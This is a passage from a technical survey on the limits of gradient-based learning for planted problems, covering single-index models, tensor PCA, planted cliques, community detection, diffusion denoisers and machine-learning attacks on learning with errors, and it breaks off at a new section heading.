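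Their version of SGD rescales the weights to length 1 after every step. Barzilai and Shamir proved the same lower bound without the rescaling, for bounded link functions and two-layer networks with common activations such as ReLU. The network may be much wider than d, but each step must use a fresh example and a loss that rewards correlation with the label. They also found a target for which the exponent is misleading. The rapidly oscillating function sin(√d·z) has information exponent 1, but its coefficient is so small that SGD makes practically no progress for at least exp(d^(1/3)) steps. (Without noise, lattice methods can solve some problems of this periodic kind.)

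Better algorithms narrowed the gap between d^(k−1) and the information threshold but did not close it. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* recounts that smoothing the loss lowers the requirement to about d^(k/2) examples, or about 32,000 for k = 3 and d = 1,000. Smoothing replaces the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over many nearby settings, which cancels more of the noise than of the signal.

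This is the limit for correlational queries. Two random candidates for θ have an overlap of about 1/√d, so their labels have a correlation of only about d^(−k/2). By the usual counting argument, correlational query algorithms then need about d^(k/2) examples or exponentially many queries, if we treat a tolerance of 1/√N as equivalent to N examples. Abbe and colleagues conjectured that SGD with squared or correlation loss could do no better, even when it reused its data.

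### Seeing the same example twice

The information exponent depends on the label, so transforming the label can lower it. The label y = z³ − 3z is uncorrelated with z and with z² − 1, but its square tends to be large when z is far from zero. The average of y² times the squared projection of x on a direction is 42 if that direction is θ and 6 if it is perpendicular to θ. Squaring y therefore lowers the exponent from 3 to 2. About d log d examples are then enough. For d = 1,000, that is roughly 7,000 examples if we ignore constant factors, compared with a million for online training on the original label. Cubing y lowers the exponent to 1, because the average of y³z is 324 rather than zero.

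Algorithms that deliberately transform the label date back to at least 2020. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) credits Chen and Meka with one from that year that learned any polynomial link function from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. Surprisingly, training with the ordinary squared loss can produce the transformation by itself. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues explained how in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024). Here is a simplified version of their explanation with one neuron, which outputs σ(w·x) and starts with weights w close to zero.

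1. In the first step, the gradient on an example (x, y) is proportional to y·x. With learning rate η, the step adds ησ′(0)·y·x to the weights.
2. When the same example comes up again, the neuron's weighted sum w·x equals ησ′(0)·y·|x|². The squared length |x|² is about d, so with a learning rate near 1/d this sum is comparable to y itself. On a different example x′, the same update contributes only about 0.03y for d = 1,000, because x·x′ is typically about √d.
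3. The second gradient on the original example contains the factor σ′(w·x), which now depends on y. Writing c for ησ′(0)|x|², the gradient includes

$$y\,\sigma'(cy)\,x=\Big(\sigma'(0)\,y+c\,\sigma''(0)\,y^2+\tfrac{c^2}{2}\sigma'''(0)\,y^3+\dots\Big)x .$$

The terms in y² and y³ are transformed labels, although the loss doesn't explicitly transform the labels. After the first step, the weights may still have no noticeable component along θ, but they contain information about the training examples, whose labels depend on θ. Dandi and colleagues call this hidden progress.

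They tested the prediction on a single ReLU neuron with d = 5,000 and batches of 15,000 examples. On the third Hermite polynomial, two steps on the same batch gave the neuron a clear overlap with θ, while steps on fresh batches did not. Both methods worked on tanh z and failed on the fourth Hermite polynomial. The fourth polynomial is even, so θ and −θ produce the same labels, and transforming the labels doesn't change this. A neuron that starts with almost no overlap therefore gets no push towards either direction, and moving towards one of them takes a number of steps that grows with d. The product of three hidden projections, z₁z₂z₃, which is related to three-bit parity, has a similar symmetry and also can't be learned in any fixed number of steps.

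Longer training also works for even polynomials. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that a two-layer network can learn any polynomial link function from about d examples in about d steps, up to logarithmic factors, if it trains on each batch for two consecutive steps. Some power of every polynomial has information exponent at most 2, or exactly 1 if the polynomial is not even, and the second step on a batch can supply that power. When the exponent is 2, the overlap grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so getting from 1/√d to a constant takes only a factor of log d longer.

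In an experiment on the third Hermite polynomial, Lee and colleagues trained a network of 1,024 ReLU neurons. When trained for 16,384 steps on one fixed data set, the network reached a low test error once the number of examples was roughly proportional to d. The same network trained online, in batches of eight, had not found the direction even with on the order of d² examples. Their work and that of Dandi and colleagues refute the conjecture that reusing data cannot reduce the number of examples needed below d^(k/2).

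### The revised limit

Transforming the label can lower the information exponent, so the natural measure of difficulty is the lowest exponent that any transformation achieves. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* defines this as the generative exponent, k*. Equivalently, k* is the lowest degree at which knowing y changes the expected value of the Hermite polynomial of z. For polynomial link functions, k* is 2 if the function is even and 1 otherwise, however high the information exponent is.

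Some link functions stay hard to learn however the label is transformed. For y = z²e^(−z²), a typical value of y leaves four possibilities for z: a small number, a large one, and their negatives. Weighted by probability, their squares average exactly 1, the same as if y were unknown. Knowing y therefore doesn't change the average of z or z², and information about θ first appears at degree four. The same work constructs smooth link functions with any generative exponent.

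It also proves that SQ algorithms and low-degree tests both need about d^(k*/2) examples when k* is at least 2. A fast algorithm reaches this bound by transforming the labels, condensing the data into a vector or a d-by-d matrix, and extracting a direction from it. The table gives the approximate number of examples for d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Link function | k | k* | Online SGD | Limit for correlational queries | Limit for SQ and low-degree methods |
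|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | 1 million | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 |
| z²e^(−z²) | 4 | 4 | 1 billion | 1 million | 1 million |

For the two polynomials, networks that reuse data have gone below the limit for correlational queries, but not the limit for SQ and low-degree methods. The latter is about d examples, which matches the information threshold up to logarithmic factors. These problems therefore never had the kind of gap that the wider hardness conjectures describe, and a fast algorithm for them already existed. A conjectured gap that grows with d remains for link functions with k* above 2. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (2026) proves SQ and low-degree lower bounds for multi-index models whenever the input distribution is the same in every direction, so the theory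 of such gaps no longer depends on inputs following a bell curve.

### Several directions at once

When data has more than one hidden direction, a network can find the most conspicuous one and miss the rest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* that gradient descent on a two-layer network can find them all for a broad class of polynomials. It uses about d examples, each containing d numbers, and about d² computing time. Reading the examples alone takes about d² operations, so neither figure can be improved much.

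The networks use activations that behave like a square near zero, so each step at the start of training multiplies a neuron's weights by nearly the same matrix. The algorithm effectively builds this matrix from the training data by weighting each example according to its label. Repeatedly multiplying by the matrix is power iteration, a standard way to find its leading eigenvectors. The hidden directions have larger eigenvalues than directions that stand out only by chance.

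The number of steps matters because components of the weights grow at different rates. Suppose each step doubles the component along one hidden direction, multiplies another by 1.8 and multiplies the noise by 1.3. After ten steps, the first hidden component has grown about three times as much as the second, and the second about 26 times as much as the noise. After a hundred steps, the first has grown about 38,000 times as much as the second, and every neuron points in practically the same direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop training the first layer at an intermediate time, when the noise is negligible but the neurons still cover all the hidden directions. A few steps, as in the experiment by Dandi and colleagues, would leave too much noise.

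The proof excludes targets with directions that stay hidden until the network has found others, even if the labels are transformed. It also needs a loss that gives every hidden direction a large eigenvalue. Squared loss weights each example by its label, so a direction shows up only if the label has a second-degree Hermite component there. Other losses weight each example by a transformed label. Zhang and colleagues expect a suitable loss to exist for most common targets, but it still has to be chosen.

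### Link functions that remain hard

When k* is 3 or more, reusing batches is no longer known to be optimal. The method of Lee and colleagues needs about d^(k*−1) examples. For z²e^(−z²) with d = 1,000, that is about a billion examples, while the best known algorithm needs about a million. In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) closed this gap with a gradient-based method that trains a two-layer network. It needs about d^(k*/2) examples for every generative exponent of 2 or more, up to logarithmic factors. In simulations with z²e^(−z²), the number of examples it needed grew roughly as d², as the theory predicts.

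The method changes training in three ways. It uses a loss designed to transform the label. Its activation is the Hermite polynomial of degree k*, which removes lower-degree terms that would add noise but no signal. At each step, it also makes many randomly perturbed copies of each neuron and averages their gradients. The copies are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the noise in their gradients mostly cancels, while the small contributions that point towards θ add up.

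The theorem requires about d^((k*+1)/2) copies per neuron, which is more than 30 million for k* = 4 and d = 1,000. The designer also has to know k* in advance. If only s coordinates of θ are non-zero, with s well below √d, a variant of the method needs only about s^(k*) examples. Chen and colleagues proved a matching SQ lower bound, so training again reaches the limit for SQ algorithms but does not pass it.

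Such link functions may be rare outside theory. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) describes functions with k* above 2 as typically fine-tuned, since small changes to them often lower k* and make the direction easier to find. Parity-like functions are the notable exception.

### Noise can open a gap again

Transforming a label also transforms its noise, which can increase the number of examples needed to find the direction. Defilippis and colleagues consider labels of the form y = √λ·f(z) + ξ, where ξ is random noise with variance 1 and λ is the signal-to-noise ratio. The signal in y has size √λ, so averaging the noise down to that level takes about 1/λ examples per dimension. If the direction can be detected only from y², the useful part is λf(z)² while the noise is still of order 1, so the number of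 examples per dimension rises to 1/λ².

The noise sensitivity exponent β is the lowest power of f(z) that is correlated with z² − 1. It is 1 for functions with a second-degree Hermite component and 2 for most others, including the fourth Hermite polynomial. For even link functions with finite β, Defilippis and colleagues proved that when the noise is strong, about d/λ examples suffice in principle. Approximate message passing, an efficient algorithm that is optimal among first-order iterative methods, needs about d/λ^β. The fourth Hermite polynomial is one of the easy cases when there is little noise, but with strong noise, λ = 0.01 and d = 1,000, it requires about 100,000 examples in principle and 10 million with approximate message passing, ignoring constants.

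A similar gap appears without added noise when the label is a sum of p functions, each with its own hidden direction. To an algorithm looking for one direction, the other p − 1 terms act as noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio is effectively 1/p. For even functions, message passing needs about p^β·d examples to tell the directions apart, while about p·d would be enough in principle. With p = 100 and β = 2, that is 10,000 examples per dimension compared with 100. The p·d figure comes from statistical-physics calculations that are not fully rigorous.

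### How far the theorems are from ordinary training

The positive results about networks assume inputs with independent bell-curve coordinates, which make the Hermite calculations exact. Images and text don't satisfy this assumption. Dandi and colleagues give a heuristic argument, but no proof, that the mechanism behind batch reuse doesn't depend on the bell curve, and that real data sets contain many near-duplicates, so even a single pass may behave like repeated training.

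Most of the proofs also assume that the network is trained one layer at a time, whereas ordinary training updates all layers together. Lee and colleagues first train the input weights and then fit the output weights. They also move the weights part of the way back towards their previous values after each pair of steps. Each neuron in their network has a polynomial activation with random coefficients. Dandi and colleagues keep the output weights fixed while the network learns the directions. Zhang and colleagues mention a concurrent analysis of standard gradient descent, but it guarantees only partial recovery of some of the directions.

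A weaker theorem can drop some of these restrictions. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2025), in *A Derandomization Framework for Structure Discovery*, allow networks of any depth, train all parameters together and accept any smooth loss. With slight regularization, the first layer ends up responding almost only to the hidden directions. But their analysis assumes unlimited data, since it minimizes the average loss over the whole bell-curve distribution, so it gives no number of examples to compare with any of the limits.

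The guarantees also describe growth rates as d increases, and the constants can be large. In Lee and colleagues' theorem, the constant grows exponentially with the polynomial's degree. Their experiment with ReLU neurons and the third Hermite polynomial is evidence that data reuse helps without the special activations, but it tests only one of the easier link functions.

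## Finding cliques, communities and weak signals in graphs and tensors

In parity and single-index problems, a learner can draw more examples when the signal is weak. Other planted problems, such as planted clique, provide a single large noisy object that contains the whole pattern. There are two ways to apply gradient descent to these problems. It can search for the pattern in one object by adjusting a candidate answer, which requires a new search for every new object. It can also adjust the weights of a neural network by training it on many objects with known patterns, which are easy to produce because whoever plants a pattern knows where it is. The trained network is then an algorithm that runs quickly on new objects.

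Plain gradient search does much worse than the best fast methods on tensors, and its success on cliques depends on where it starts. Trained networks match the best methods on graphs with two communities and come within a constant factor of them on cliques. In these results, neither approach crosses a computational threshold in a way that persists as the problem grows.

### A weak direction in a tensor

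In tensor PCA (principal component analysis) of order 3, the data form an n × n × n cube of numbers. Entry (i, j, k) is λvᵢvⱼvₖ plus random noise of size 1, where v is a hidden vector of length 1 and λ is the signal strength. With n = 10,000 and λ = 1,000, the signal in any one entry is only about 0.001.

A natural way to find v is to find the unit vector x that maximizes the sum of all entries, each multiplied by the matching xᵢxⱼxₖ. At x = v, the signal contributes λ to this sum. Noise alone can produce a sum of about √n if x is chosen to fit it, so v stands out once λ exceeds a constant times √n. But nobody knows a fast way to find the best x at that strength. The table gives the signal strengths at which different approaches start to work, ignoring constants.

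| Approach | Signal strength λ | For n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | n^(1/2) | 100 |
| Best known fast methods | n^(3/4) | 1,000 |
| Plain gradient descent from a random start | n | 10,000 |

One of the fast methods rearranges the cube into an ordinary matrix and finds the matrix's leading direction. Das and Schramm (2026), in *Averaged Annealed Markov Chains Achieve the Algorithmic Threshold for Tensor PCA*, review the evidence that no fast method works below n^(3/4). Low-degree tests fail below that threshold, as do statistical query algorithms in a version of the problem with many samples. A reduction from a variant of planted clique points to the same threshold.

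The squares of the three strengths are n, n^(3/2) and n². These are also the numbers of examples needed to learn a single-index model with information exponent 3 in principle, with correlational query algorithms and with online SGD, respectively. Transforming the labels made it possible to learn that model with fewer than n^(3/2) examples, but the same method can't be used on a tensor because it has no labels.

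### The flat region around a random start

Gradient descent needs such a strong signal because, as in single-index models, a random start has an overlap m of only about 1/√n with v, or 0.01 for n = 10,000. The signal's part of the score is λm³, so its pull towards v is about 3λm², which is 3λ/n at the start. With λ = 1,000, the pull is 0.3, while the noise contributes a random push of about 1.7 along the same line. With λ = 10,000, the pull is 3, which exceeds the noise. A much better random start is practically impossible, because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies in a narrow band around the "equator", where the overlap with v is close to zero.

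Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2018), in *Algorithmic thresholds for tensor PCA*, proved that gradient descent finds v in a time that doesn't grow with n when λ exceeds n by a factor of any small positive power of n, if its random start has positive overlap with v. The same holds for Langevin dynamics, which adds random kicks to gradient descent, with a temperature that sets their strength relative to the gradient. They conjectured that both methods fail from a random start when λ is below n, but they proved failure only for Langevin dynamics from a special kind of start that depends on the noise in the tensor.

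Ben Arous and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the flat region rather than to the exponentially many misleading peaks that the noise creates in the score. If we remove the noise from the tensor, the misleading peaks disappear, yet Langevin dynamics still takes exponential time when λ is well below n, because its random kicks push the overlap back towards zero faster than the signal can raise it.

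Averaging the gradient over many random positions can get around the flat region, as Biroli, Cammarota and Ricci-Tersenghi (2019) proposed in *How to iron out rough landscapes and get optimal performances*. Most of the noise cancels while the signal remains, as when smoothing the loss in a single-index model. Heuristic calculations and simulations suggested that this method works down to n^(3/4).

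Das and Schramm proved that a single search path is enough to obtain the average. They first proved this for hidden vectors whose entries all have the same size, then used Langevin dynamics to extend the result to arbitrary directions. For a tensor of order 3, the method has three steps.

1. Run Langevin dynamics at high temperature from a random start and average all the positions it visits. No single position has a noticeable overlap with v, but near the threshold the average direction has an overlap of about n^(−1/4), or 0.1 for n = 10,000.
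2. Rescale the average to the length of an ordinary position and use it as a new starting point.
3. Lower the temperature and continue. With λ = 1,000, the pull towards v is now about 30 instead of 0.3.

The proof is difficult mainly because the new starting point depends on the noise in the tensor, so the noise might oppose the signal more strongly there than at an unrelated point. Das and Schramm show that the noise doesn't stop the search. The method reaches the n^(3/4) threshold up to a constant factor without any step designed specifically for tensors.

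It is still much slower than the alternatives. For vectors with entries of equal size, the proof gives an upper bound of about n⁹ operations, compared with n³ for the best spectral methods, although Das and Schramm suspect their analysis overstates this number. They also believe averaging is necessary. Their result doesn't contradict the open conjecture that a search at a fixed temperature fails below n.

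### Bad minima that do no harm

The related spiked matrix-tensor model shows more directly that the number of bad solutions can be a poor guide to whether gradient descent will succeed. The learner receives a noisy tensor and a noisy matrix built from the same hidden vector. The matrix's pull toward that vector is proportional to the current estimate's overlap with it, not to the square of the overlap, so the region around a random start is less flat.

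Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, analysed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let Δ₂ be the variance of the noise in the matrix and Δ₃ the variance of the noise in a tensor of order 3. Gradient flow finds the hidden vector if

$$\Delta_2 \;<\; \frac{\sqrt{\Delta_3^2+8\Delta_3}-\Delta_3}{4}.$$

For Δ₃ = 1, gradient flow works up to Δ₂ = 0.5. Approximate message passing, the best known fast method for this model, works up to Δ₂ = 1, so gradient flow tolerates only half as much noise variance in the matrix.

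Gradient flow can find the hidden vector even when the loss has bad minima, which are points unrelated to the hidden vector where the loss is lower than at all nearby points. With Δ₃ = 1, there are no bad minima at 1/Δ₂ = 2.7. At 1/Δ₂ = 2.3 there are exponentially many, but gradient flow still succeeds. It fails at 1/Δ₂ = 1.9.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues explain this by identifying which minima gradient flow reaches from a random start. It first approaches the bad minima with the highest loss, which are the most numerous and the least stable. As the signal gets stronger, these minima are the first to develop a downhill direction, which points towards the hidden vector. Many deeper minima remain stable, but gradient flow from a random start almost never reaches them.

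The explanation agrees with numerical solutions of the gradient flow equations, but it relies on methods from theoretical physics and is not a proof. Having no bad minima doesn't guarantee a quick search. In Sarao Mannelli, Krzakala and colleagues (2019), *Passed & Spurious*, gradient flow slowed down drastically even in part of the region without bad minima.

The order in which the search uses the data also matters. *Marvels and Pitfalls of the Langevin Algorithm in Noisy High-dimensional Inference* (2018) describes a simple fix for the range where Langevin dynamics fails, in which the search starts with only the matrix and then gradually adds the tensor's part of the loss. This requires separate access to the two parts of the loss, which a generic search doesn't have.

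It is unclear how far the analysis extends to other problems. *Statistical physics of complex systems* (2024) calls the matrix-tensor model "the (pathological) exception rather than the rule", because the conditions behind the explanation don't generally hold elsewhere. It also notes that neural networks are trained with SGD, not with gradient flow or Langevin dynamics.

### Planted clique: two starting points

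Results on local search for planted clique have been mostly discouraging. In 1992 Mark Jerrum studied the Metropolis process, which moves from one clique to another by adding or removing a vertex at random, with a preference for larger cliques. He showed that it can take too long to find planted cliques smaller than about √n in a graph with n vertices. In *Almost-Linear Planted Cliques Elude the Metropolis Process* (2022), Chen, Mossel and Zadik proved that the process also fails on much larger cliques. When it starts from the empty set, it does not find planted cliques of size n^α in polynomial time for any α below 1.

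For n = 10,000 and α = 0.9, that would be a clique of almost 4,000 vertices, although the theorem is about graphs that grow without limit. Picking the vertices with the most neighbours finds cliques of this size. At low temperature the Metropolis process almost never removes a vertex, so it becomes a greedy search, which fails in the same way.

Gheissari, Jagannath and Xu (2023), in *Finding planted cliques using gradient descent*, let the search move through all sets of vertices instead of only cliques. The loss for a set U is

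$$H(U) = -(\text{edges inside } U) + \gamma\,(\text{missing edges inside } U),$$

where γ sets the penalty for each missing edge. A step adds or removes whichever vertex lowers the loss most, which is the equivalent of gradient descent for sets. With γ above 3 and a planted clique of at least some constant times √n vertices, a search that begins with the whole graph finds the clique in at most n + 2k steps, with high probability. When it begins with the empty set, it fails for cliques of size n^α for any α below 1, just as the Metropolis process does.

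Their simulation, with 5,000 vertices and a planted clique of 70, shows why the starting point matters. A clique member has on average about 35 more neighbours than other vertices, which is one standard deviation. A search that starts from the whole graph first removes the vertices with the fewest neighbours, most of which are outside the clique. As the set shrinks, the clique makes up more of it and its members stand out more. But a search that starts from the empty set has little information for choosing its first vertices and soon ends in one of the many small near-cliques that arise by chance. In the simulation, these contained no members of the planted clique.

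Neither starting point contains any information about the clique, so a failure from one of them is weak evidence about gradient methods in general. The successful search finds cliques down to the √n scale, the same limit as the best fast methods.

### A network trained to find cliques

Levinas and Louzoun (2022), in *Planted Dense Subgraphs in Dense Random Graphs Can Be Recovered*, used gradient descent to train a graph neural network. The network attaches a list of numbers to each vertex and repeatedly updates it using the numbers at other vertices. It then outputs a score for how likely each vertex is to belong to the clique.

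The graphs had between 128 and 8,192 vertices. For each combination of graph size and clique size k, Levinas and Louzoun generated 20 graphs and trained on 12 at a time, so that each graph was used for testing once. They counted the network as successful if the 2k highest-scoring vertices included at least half of the clique, from which a standard clean-up step can usually recover the rest.

By this measure, the network could find cliques of about 0.825√n vertices if its inputs included counts of small patterns around each vertex, and about 0.866√n if they included only the number of neighbours. For 8,192 vertices, 0.825√n is about 75, while the theoretical guarantee for message passing, 0.61√n, is about 55. The trained network is thus somewhat worse than message passing at finding cliques, but it is more flexible, because the same design can be retrained to find other dense patterns at the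 √n scale.

Levinas and Louzoun found no sign of success below that scale and conjectured that no efficient learning algorithm can get there. The planted clique conjecture already implies much of this. Once trained, a network of moderate size is a fast algorithm, however long the training took. If no fast algorithm can find much smaller cliques, training cannot produce one. (Strictly speaking, the conjecture must also rule out algorithms that someone has prepared separately for each graph size, since training could use unlimited time to prepare them.)

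### Communities and the Kesten–Stigum threshold

Suppose the n vertices of a graph belong to two hidden groups of equal size. An edge joins two vertices with probability a/n if they are in the same group and b/n if they are in different groups. The task is to assign vertices to groups noticeably better than chance. For large graphs, this is possible when

$$(a-b)^2 > 2(a+b),$$

which is called the Kesten–Stigum condition. With a = 8 and b = 2, the left side is 36 and the right side is 20, so the groups can be found. With a = 6 and b = 3, the two sides are 9 and 18. A vertex then has twice as many neighbours in its own group as in the other, on average, but no algorithm can do better than chance by a fixed margin as the graph grows.

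The condition arises because more distant vertices are more numerous but individually less informative. A vertex has d = (a + b)/2 neighbours on average, so about dʳ vertices lie at distance r from it. The group labels of two neighbours have correlation s = (a − b)/(a + b), which falls to sʳ at distance r. Adding up the evidence from all vertices at that distance gives a signal of about (ds)ʳ and noise of about d^(r/2). Their ratio, (ds²)^(r/2), grows with distance only if ds² is above 1, which is the Kesten–Stigum condition in another form. In the two examples, ds² is 1.8 and 0.5.

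With two equal groups, belief propagation, a form of message passing, works down to the information threshold, so there is no gap. Researchers conjecture that a gap exists with more than four groups. For q equal groups, the Kesten–Stigum condition is (a − b)² > q(a + (q − 1)b).

Chen, Li and Bruna (2017), in *Supervised Community Detection with Line Graph Neural Networks*, trained 30-layer graph neural networks on both kinds of problem. One version also sends information along edges and, as in belief propagation, prevents it from returning immediately to the vertex it came from.

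For two groups, the networks were trained on 6,000 graphs of 1,000 vertices for each choice of a and b. They matched belief propagation across the signal strengths tested, including near the threshold, and even a version with no non-linear activations did so. The networks therefore learned a method as good as the best known one without being given the formula used to generate the graphs.

Only the five-group experiment might suggest that a network crossed the Kesten–Stigum threshold. The graphs had 400 vertices, with a = 0 and b = 18, so edges only joined vertices from different groups. The two sides of the Kesten–Stigum condition are 324 and 360, which puts the problem about 10% below that threshold but still above the information threshold. Chen and colleagues measured success on a scale where 0 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect answer. Belief propagation scored 0.14, a basic graph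 network 0.17 and the version with messages along edges 0.21. The best network labelled about 37% of vertices correctly, and belief propagation about 31%.

This is an improvement on finite graphs, but it isn't evidence of crossing the asymptotic threshold. Belief propagation also scored clearly above zero, although its score should tend to zero at this signal strength as the graph grows. Part of the score comes from how it is calculated. Group names are arbitrary, so the score is based on the best of the 120 ways to match the five predicted groups to the five true ones. Even random labels would therefore score roughly 0.05 on a graph of this size.

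The graphs are also too small for the threshold to have much effect. A vertex has about 14 neighbours on average and around 200 vertices at distance two, so nearly the whole graph is within three steps. With ds² = 0.9, the ratio of signal to noise falls by only about 5% per step, so it falls little over that distance. Graphs this small and dense also contain many short loops, which belief propagation ignores but a trained network may be able to use.

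Chen and colleagues did not test whether their network's advantage persists when the graph grows with a and b fixed, and they warn that it may vanish.

### When a denoiser cannot learn the best answer

Diffusion models generate images and other data using a network trained to remove noise. The training objective is to estimate an object x from a noisy version of it with the smallest possible squared error, a task closely related to score estimation. To generate a new object, the model starts with no signal and repeatedly moves towards the network's current estimate while adding fresh noise. If removing the noise is a planted problem with a computational gap, a fast network cannot learn the best possible estimate, even with unlimited training data.

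Montanari and Vu (2025), in *Computational bottlenecks for denoising diffusions*, studied random matrices that are easy to generate without diffusion. Each n × n matrix x has entries uᵢuⱼ, where u is a vector with k randomly chosen entries equal to plus or minus 1/√k and the other n − k equal to zero. The denoiser receives tx plus noise of variance t in each entry, so the signal is clearer when t is larger. When k is much larger than √n but much smaller than n, accurate denoising is possible in principle for t above 2k log(n/k), but researchers believe that no fast algorithm does better than a constant guess until t reaches n/2.

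As a result, the generation process fails to produce the planted pattern. When t is small, the best fast estimate is practically zero, so the process accumulates only noise. Once t exceeds n/2, the denoiser could detect a planted matrix, but none is present, so it keeps returning zero. The best possible denoiser would have begun to build up a pattern before that point.

Montanari and Vu proved that some fast denoisers have training error almost as low as any fast algorithm can achieve, yet generate completely wrong samples. They also proved that every nearly optimal fast denoiser fails in this way if it meets some technical conditions and small changes in its input cause only proportionately small changes in its output. Both results assume that the gap exists.

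They tested the prediction with a graph neural network, using n = 350 and k = 20. The true matrix was zero in half of the training cases. At this size, the trained denoiser had a lower error than the usual baselines, a standard spectral method and 25 steps of power iteration, but it did not get past the barrier at t = n/2 = 175. The formula for the information threshold gives about 114, though both figures are approximate for such small matrices.

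Nearly all the matrices generated with this denoiser were close to zero, when half should have had a norm of 1. The average distance between the generated and correct distributions was at least 0.48, close to the theoretical prediction of 0.50.

The limit applies to learning by denoising, and fast generation is still possible by other means. Montanari and Vu construct a fast procedure that draws a correct sample at the start and then steers the process towards it, whatever the noisy input. It generates perfect samples but has a very poor denoising error, so ordinary training would not produce it. Another solution runs the diffusion on the vector u, which is easy to denoise, and computes the matrix afterwards. This works only if the designer already knows that such a vector underlies the data, and discovering that from examples can be hard.

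## Recovering secrets from noisy equations

Learning with errors (LWE) is a planted problem that cryptographers use because they believe it is hard. The hidden pattern is a secret list of n whole numbers, and each example is an equation in those numbers with a small error in its answer. New encryption standards are safe only if nobody can recover such secrets in a reasonable time, so specialists have been attacking the problem since 2005. A network that recovered full-size secrets would be much stronger evidence against the hardness conjectures than success on cliques or parities.

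### A secret with three entries

Suppose the secret is s = (2, 5, 1) and all arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after division by 11 counts. Each example consists of a vector a of three random coefficients and an answer b, which equals a·s plus an error of −1, 0 or 1.

| Coefficients a | Exact answer | Error | Answer b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 7) | 20, which leaves 9 | +1 | 10 |
| (3, 6, 2) | 38, which leaves 5 | −1 | 4 |
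| (9, 2, 5) | 33, which leaves 0 | +1 | 1 |

The learner gets only the first and last columns. Gaussian elimination treats the answers as exact and returns (7, 7, 9). All three entries are wrong, although no answer was off by more than 1. As with noisy parities, elimination adds the errors along with the equations. Here it also multiplies the errors by numbers as large as 10, so they soon spread over the whole range from 0 to 10.

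Another equation can rule out the wrong secret. For the coefficients (5, 2, 8), the true secret gives 6 and the wrong one gives 0, so the noisy answer will be 5, 6 or 7, none of which the wrong secret can produce. A computer can test all 1,331 possible secrets, and the expected number of wrong secrets that fit eight equations is about 0.04. For a given modulus and error size, the number of equations needed grows in proportion to n, but the number of possible secrets grows exponentially.

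Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *SALSA* that without the modulus, ordinary linear regression would recover the secret despite the errors. When the modulus is 2 and the errors are random bit flips, LWE becomes learning parity with noise.

### Why cryptographers trust the problem

A lattice is a regular grid of points in n dimensions. Finding its shortest non-zero vector is easy in two dimensions, but the best known exact algorithms take time exponential in n. Oded Regev introduced LWE in 2005 and proved that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, even on their worst instances. Later proofs removed the need for a quantum computer. No comparable proof links planted clique to the worst instances of another problem.

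The original guarantee applies to secrets whose entries can be any number modulo q, with errors that grow roughly as √n. Practical systems often use smaller secrets and errors for efficiency. Some schemes for homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data, use sparse secrets, in which most entries are zero. The theoretical guarantees for these variants are weaker at the same dimension. For example, if LWE with unrestricted secrets is hard in dimension 256, the known reductions support the hardness of LWE with secrets of zeros and ones only when the dimension is around 2,048 or more. All the notable successes of neural networks on LWE have been with sparse secrets.

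### One network for each secret

In 2022, Wenger and colleagues trained transformers to predict b from a, using examples that all shared one secret. A network that predicts b better than chance must have learned something about the secret, and the researchers recovered the secret by comparing the network's outputs on related inputs. This often worked long before the predictions became accurate.

Modular arithmetic was a bigger obstacle than the errors. Even with exact answers, the transformers failed to learn unrestricted secrets with more than two entries at the moduli tested, while elimination needs only about as many equations as the secret has entries. The transformers did better with secrets made of zeros and a few ones. In dimension 128 with modulus 251, they recovered secrets with three ones, using about five million examples and 46 hours on two GPUs. There are only 341,376 such secrets,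 so a computer could easily try them all. Someone attacking Kyber, the encryption scheme that the US standards agency NIST chose for standardization, would see only about a thousand equations. Wenger and colleagues did not claim to beat existing attacks or to threaten real systems.

The experiments also suggested that learning was hard because the sums wrap around the modulus. When the coefficients were restricted to the lowest 40% of their range, the network recovered secrets with 15 ones among 50 entries, compared with four at full range. Smaller coefficients produce smaller sums, which wrap around less often.

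### Lattice reduction before training

*SALSA PICANTE* (Li, Malhou and colleagues, 2023) used this observation by applying lattice reduction, the main tool of classical attacks, before training. Lattice reduction combines the original equations into new ones with smaller coefficients. In dimension 350, about 1,400 original equations yielded four million training examples, and the network recovered a secret with 60 ones that a standard lattice attack did not find. In dimension 256, with 31 ones, the network took 70 hours, compared with 230 to 240 hours for the standard attack on the same machines. *SALSA VERDE* (2023) raised the record to 63 ones in dimension 512 with a 41-bit modulus.

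Reduction, like elimination, makes the errors larger. Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* that after reduction the errors had 70% to 90% of the spread of completely random numbers, so the networks learn from answers that are mostly noise.

Reduction also leaves some coefficients at full size. Researchers call non-zero secret entries "cruel" if they multiply these coefficients and "cool" if they multiply the reduced ones. The Cool & Cruel method uses the same reduced equations without training a network. It tries combinations of cruel entries, then recovers the cool ones with simple statistics. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) found that trained transformers recovered only secrets with at most three cruel entries, however many cool ones there were.

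The number of possible secrets is therefore a misleading measure of what a network has achieved. In dimension 512, there are about 10⁹¹ secrets with 75 ones. But if reduction leaves 46 columns at full size and seven of the secret's ones fall in those columns, those seven can be arranged in only 54 million ways. Checking each arrangement is still difficult because the answers are so noisy.

### More data and repeated examples

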